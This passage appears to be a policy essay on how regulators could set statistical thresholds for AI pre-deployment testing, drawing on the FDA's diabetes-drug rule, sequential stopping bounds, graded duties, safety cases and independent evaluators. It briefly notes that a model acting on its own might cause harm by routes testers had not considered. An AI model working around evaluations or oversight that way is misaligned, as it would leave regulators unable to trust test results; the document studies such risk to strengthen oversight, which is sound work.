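The US Food and Drug Administration has tried an upper-end rule. In December 2008 it told makers of new type 2 diabetes drugs to compare how often heart attacks and similar events occurred with the drug and without it. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

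If a drug has no effect on heart risk, a trial needs about 122 cardiovascular events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a hazard ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to have the same chance of ruling out 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 611 events require about 30,000 patient-years. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* counted 17 large trials, completed or under way, with more than 140,000 participants. All five completed trials had ruled out the unacceptable risk.

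The trials also found effects the rule was not designed to detect, including more hospital admissions for heart failure in one trial and fewer cardiovascular deaths in another. But according to the FDA, its advisers concluded in 2018 that the need for later trials should depend on signs of risk during a drug's development. The FDA announced that its 2020 draft guidance dropped the recommendation that trials of every new diabetes drug rule out a set degree of risk.

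The main objection to the diabetes rule was the cost of proving safety for drugs that were mostly safe. That objection is weaker for automated hacking tasks, since running 400 instead of 40 costs far less than recruiting thousands of patients. It is much stronger for trials that measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory, and it also applies to rare failures. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, Kaur calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate takes 92,097 trials without any harm. For such risks, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that tests finding no harm cannot certify safety, and rely on other evidence.

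An ordinary 95% interval assumes a test of fixed length. If a developer may keep testing until the interval's upper end drops below the cutoff, each check adds another chance of passing by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the probability of failures of a kind not yet seen, which remains valid however often the tester checks it. The tester stops when this limit falls below a set threshold. The paper proves that the method controls the chance of stopping too early and that testing eventually ends. A law could use such a limit to let developers add tasks without rewarding them for stopping at a lucky moment.

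### Graded duties

Lawmakers can also make the consequence depend on how clear the result is. ILAC gives a scheme with four outcomes.

| Result | Score with 40 tasks (margin 11 points) | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Below 9% | None |
| Conditional pass | 9% to 20% | More testing and monitoring |
| Conditional fail | 20% to 31% | Access for vetted users only |
| Fail | Above 31% | Full restrictions |

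The duties in the last column are invented. The score of 15% would be a conditional pass with 40 tasks and a pass with 400, where the margin is 3.5 points. British nuclear regulation uses a similar division. According to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

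Graded duties make a small error near a boundary matter less, because the next duty is only somewhat stricter, but they also create three boundaries to argue about instead of one. The scheme above is easiest to defend when the middle duties are cheap and reversible, such as extra monitoring.

Koessler and colleagues would not let any numerical risk threshold decide alone. They argue that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable and that a binding threshold would reward companies for producing low estimates. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which risk estimates would help set. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are more willing to act on imperfect numbers, and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. Both positions are reasonable for a company's internal decisions. But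 if a threshold only informs the decision to impose a legal duty, the developer has little warning of when the duty applies, so a regulator that departs from the number should at least have to publish its reasons.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability tests with benchmarks of how safely a model behaves. Its effect would depend on whether a legal duty applies when both tests indicate danger or when either does. Suppose each test misses 10% of dangerous models, independently of the other. Requiring both to indicate danger would miss 19% of dangerous models. Requiring only one would miss 1%, but a false alarm from either test would trigger the duty.

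### Declared assumptions and safety cases

A confidence interval does not account for errors in the assumptions behind the test. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to publish those assumptions and justify them to outside experts. For the hacking test, the developer would have to show that it had considered the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the tasks could not cause the harm by another route, and that it had adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

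Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, for instance by giving evaluators a model without safety training while the public gets only a monitored version. They see no current way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find methods humans had not considered. They would halt development if the assumptions are not justified. Since they say many of the assumptions cannot be justified today, a strict reviewer could stop almost any advanced project. A milder rule would let development continue but bar the developer from using the test as proof of safety. In the example, the 15% score would no longer release the developer from the duty.

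A safety case goes further by setting out the whole argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Engineers have long used them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Lee and colleagues explain that the method relies on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it. If a safety case rests on four independent claims and the developer is 90% confident in each, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. Stating the confidence in each claim would show this. Kaur suggests that a safety case should not claim more confidence than its evidence supports, but doubts whether the calculation would work for cases that mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

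*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against averaging a strong finding and a serious weakness into one score. When evidence leaves several credible possibilities, it proposes asking whether the same action would be justified under each. In the example, requiring the developer to keep running its existing monitoring software may be justified at both 7% and 29%, in which case nobody needs to resolve the uncertainty. Requiring it to withdraw the model is probably justified at only one of those figures, so the regulator should ask for the 400 tasks first.

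### Independent testing

Several proposals would have someone other than the developer run the test. One argument for leaving the burden of proof with developers is that they know more about their models than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning in several proposals and proves that mechanisms based on it can work only for some kinds of standard. An independent tester could check the developer's evidence while the burden of proof stays with the developer.

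A government tester can have conflicts of interest too, since the NSA director both sets and applies the classified standard under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding federally funded research centres as assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. According to the paper, the extra step would take time and resources.

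That time matters if the law sets a deadline. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluation before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under this proposal the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The deadline would act as a burden of proof, because an unfinished test would count in the developer's favour. An understaffed agency would then approve models by default. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release, which would shift more of the burden of delay to developers. A compromise would pause the deadline whenever a developer is late in providing access and allow one short extension if the interval still reaches the cutoff.

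Independent testers also need a common method, or companies with identical models could still get different results. Anterola and colleagues want a shared minimum threshold with a shared measurement procedure, and would let companies adopt stricter ones. Khan objects to the evaluation agency developing its methods with the companies it measures, but acknowledges that the government lacks the model access and expertise to do this alone. She suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.
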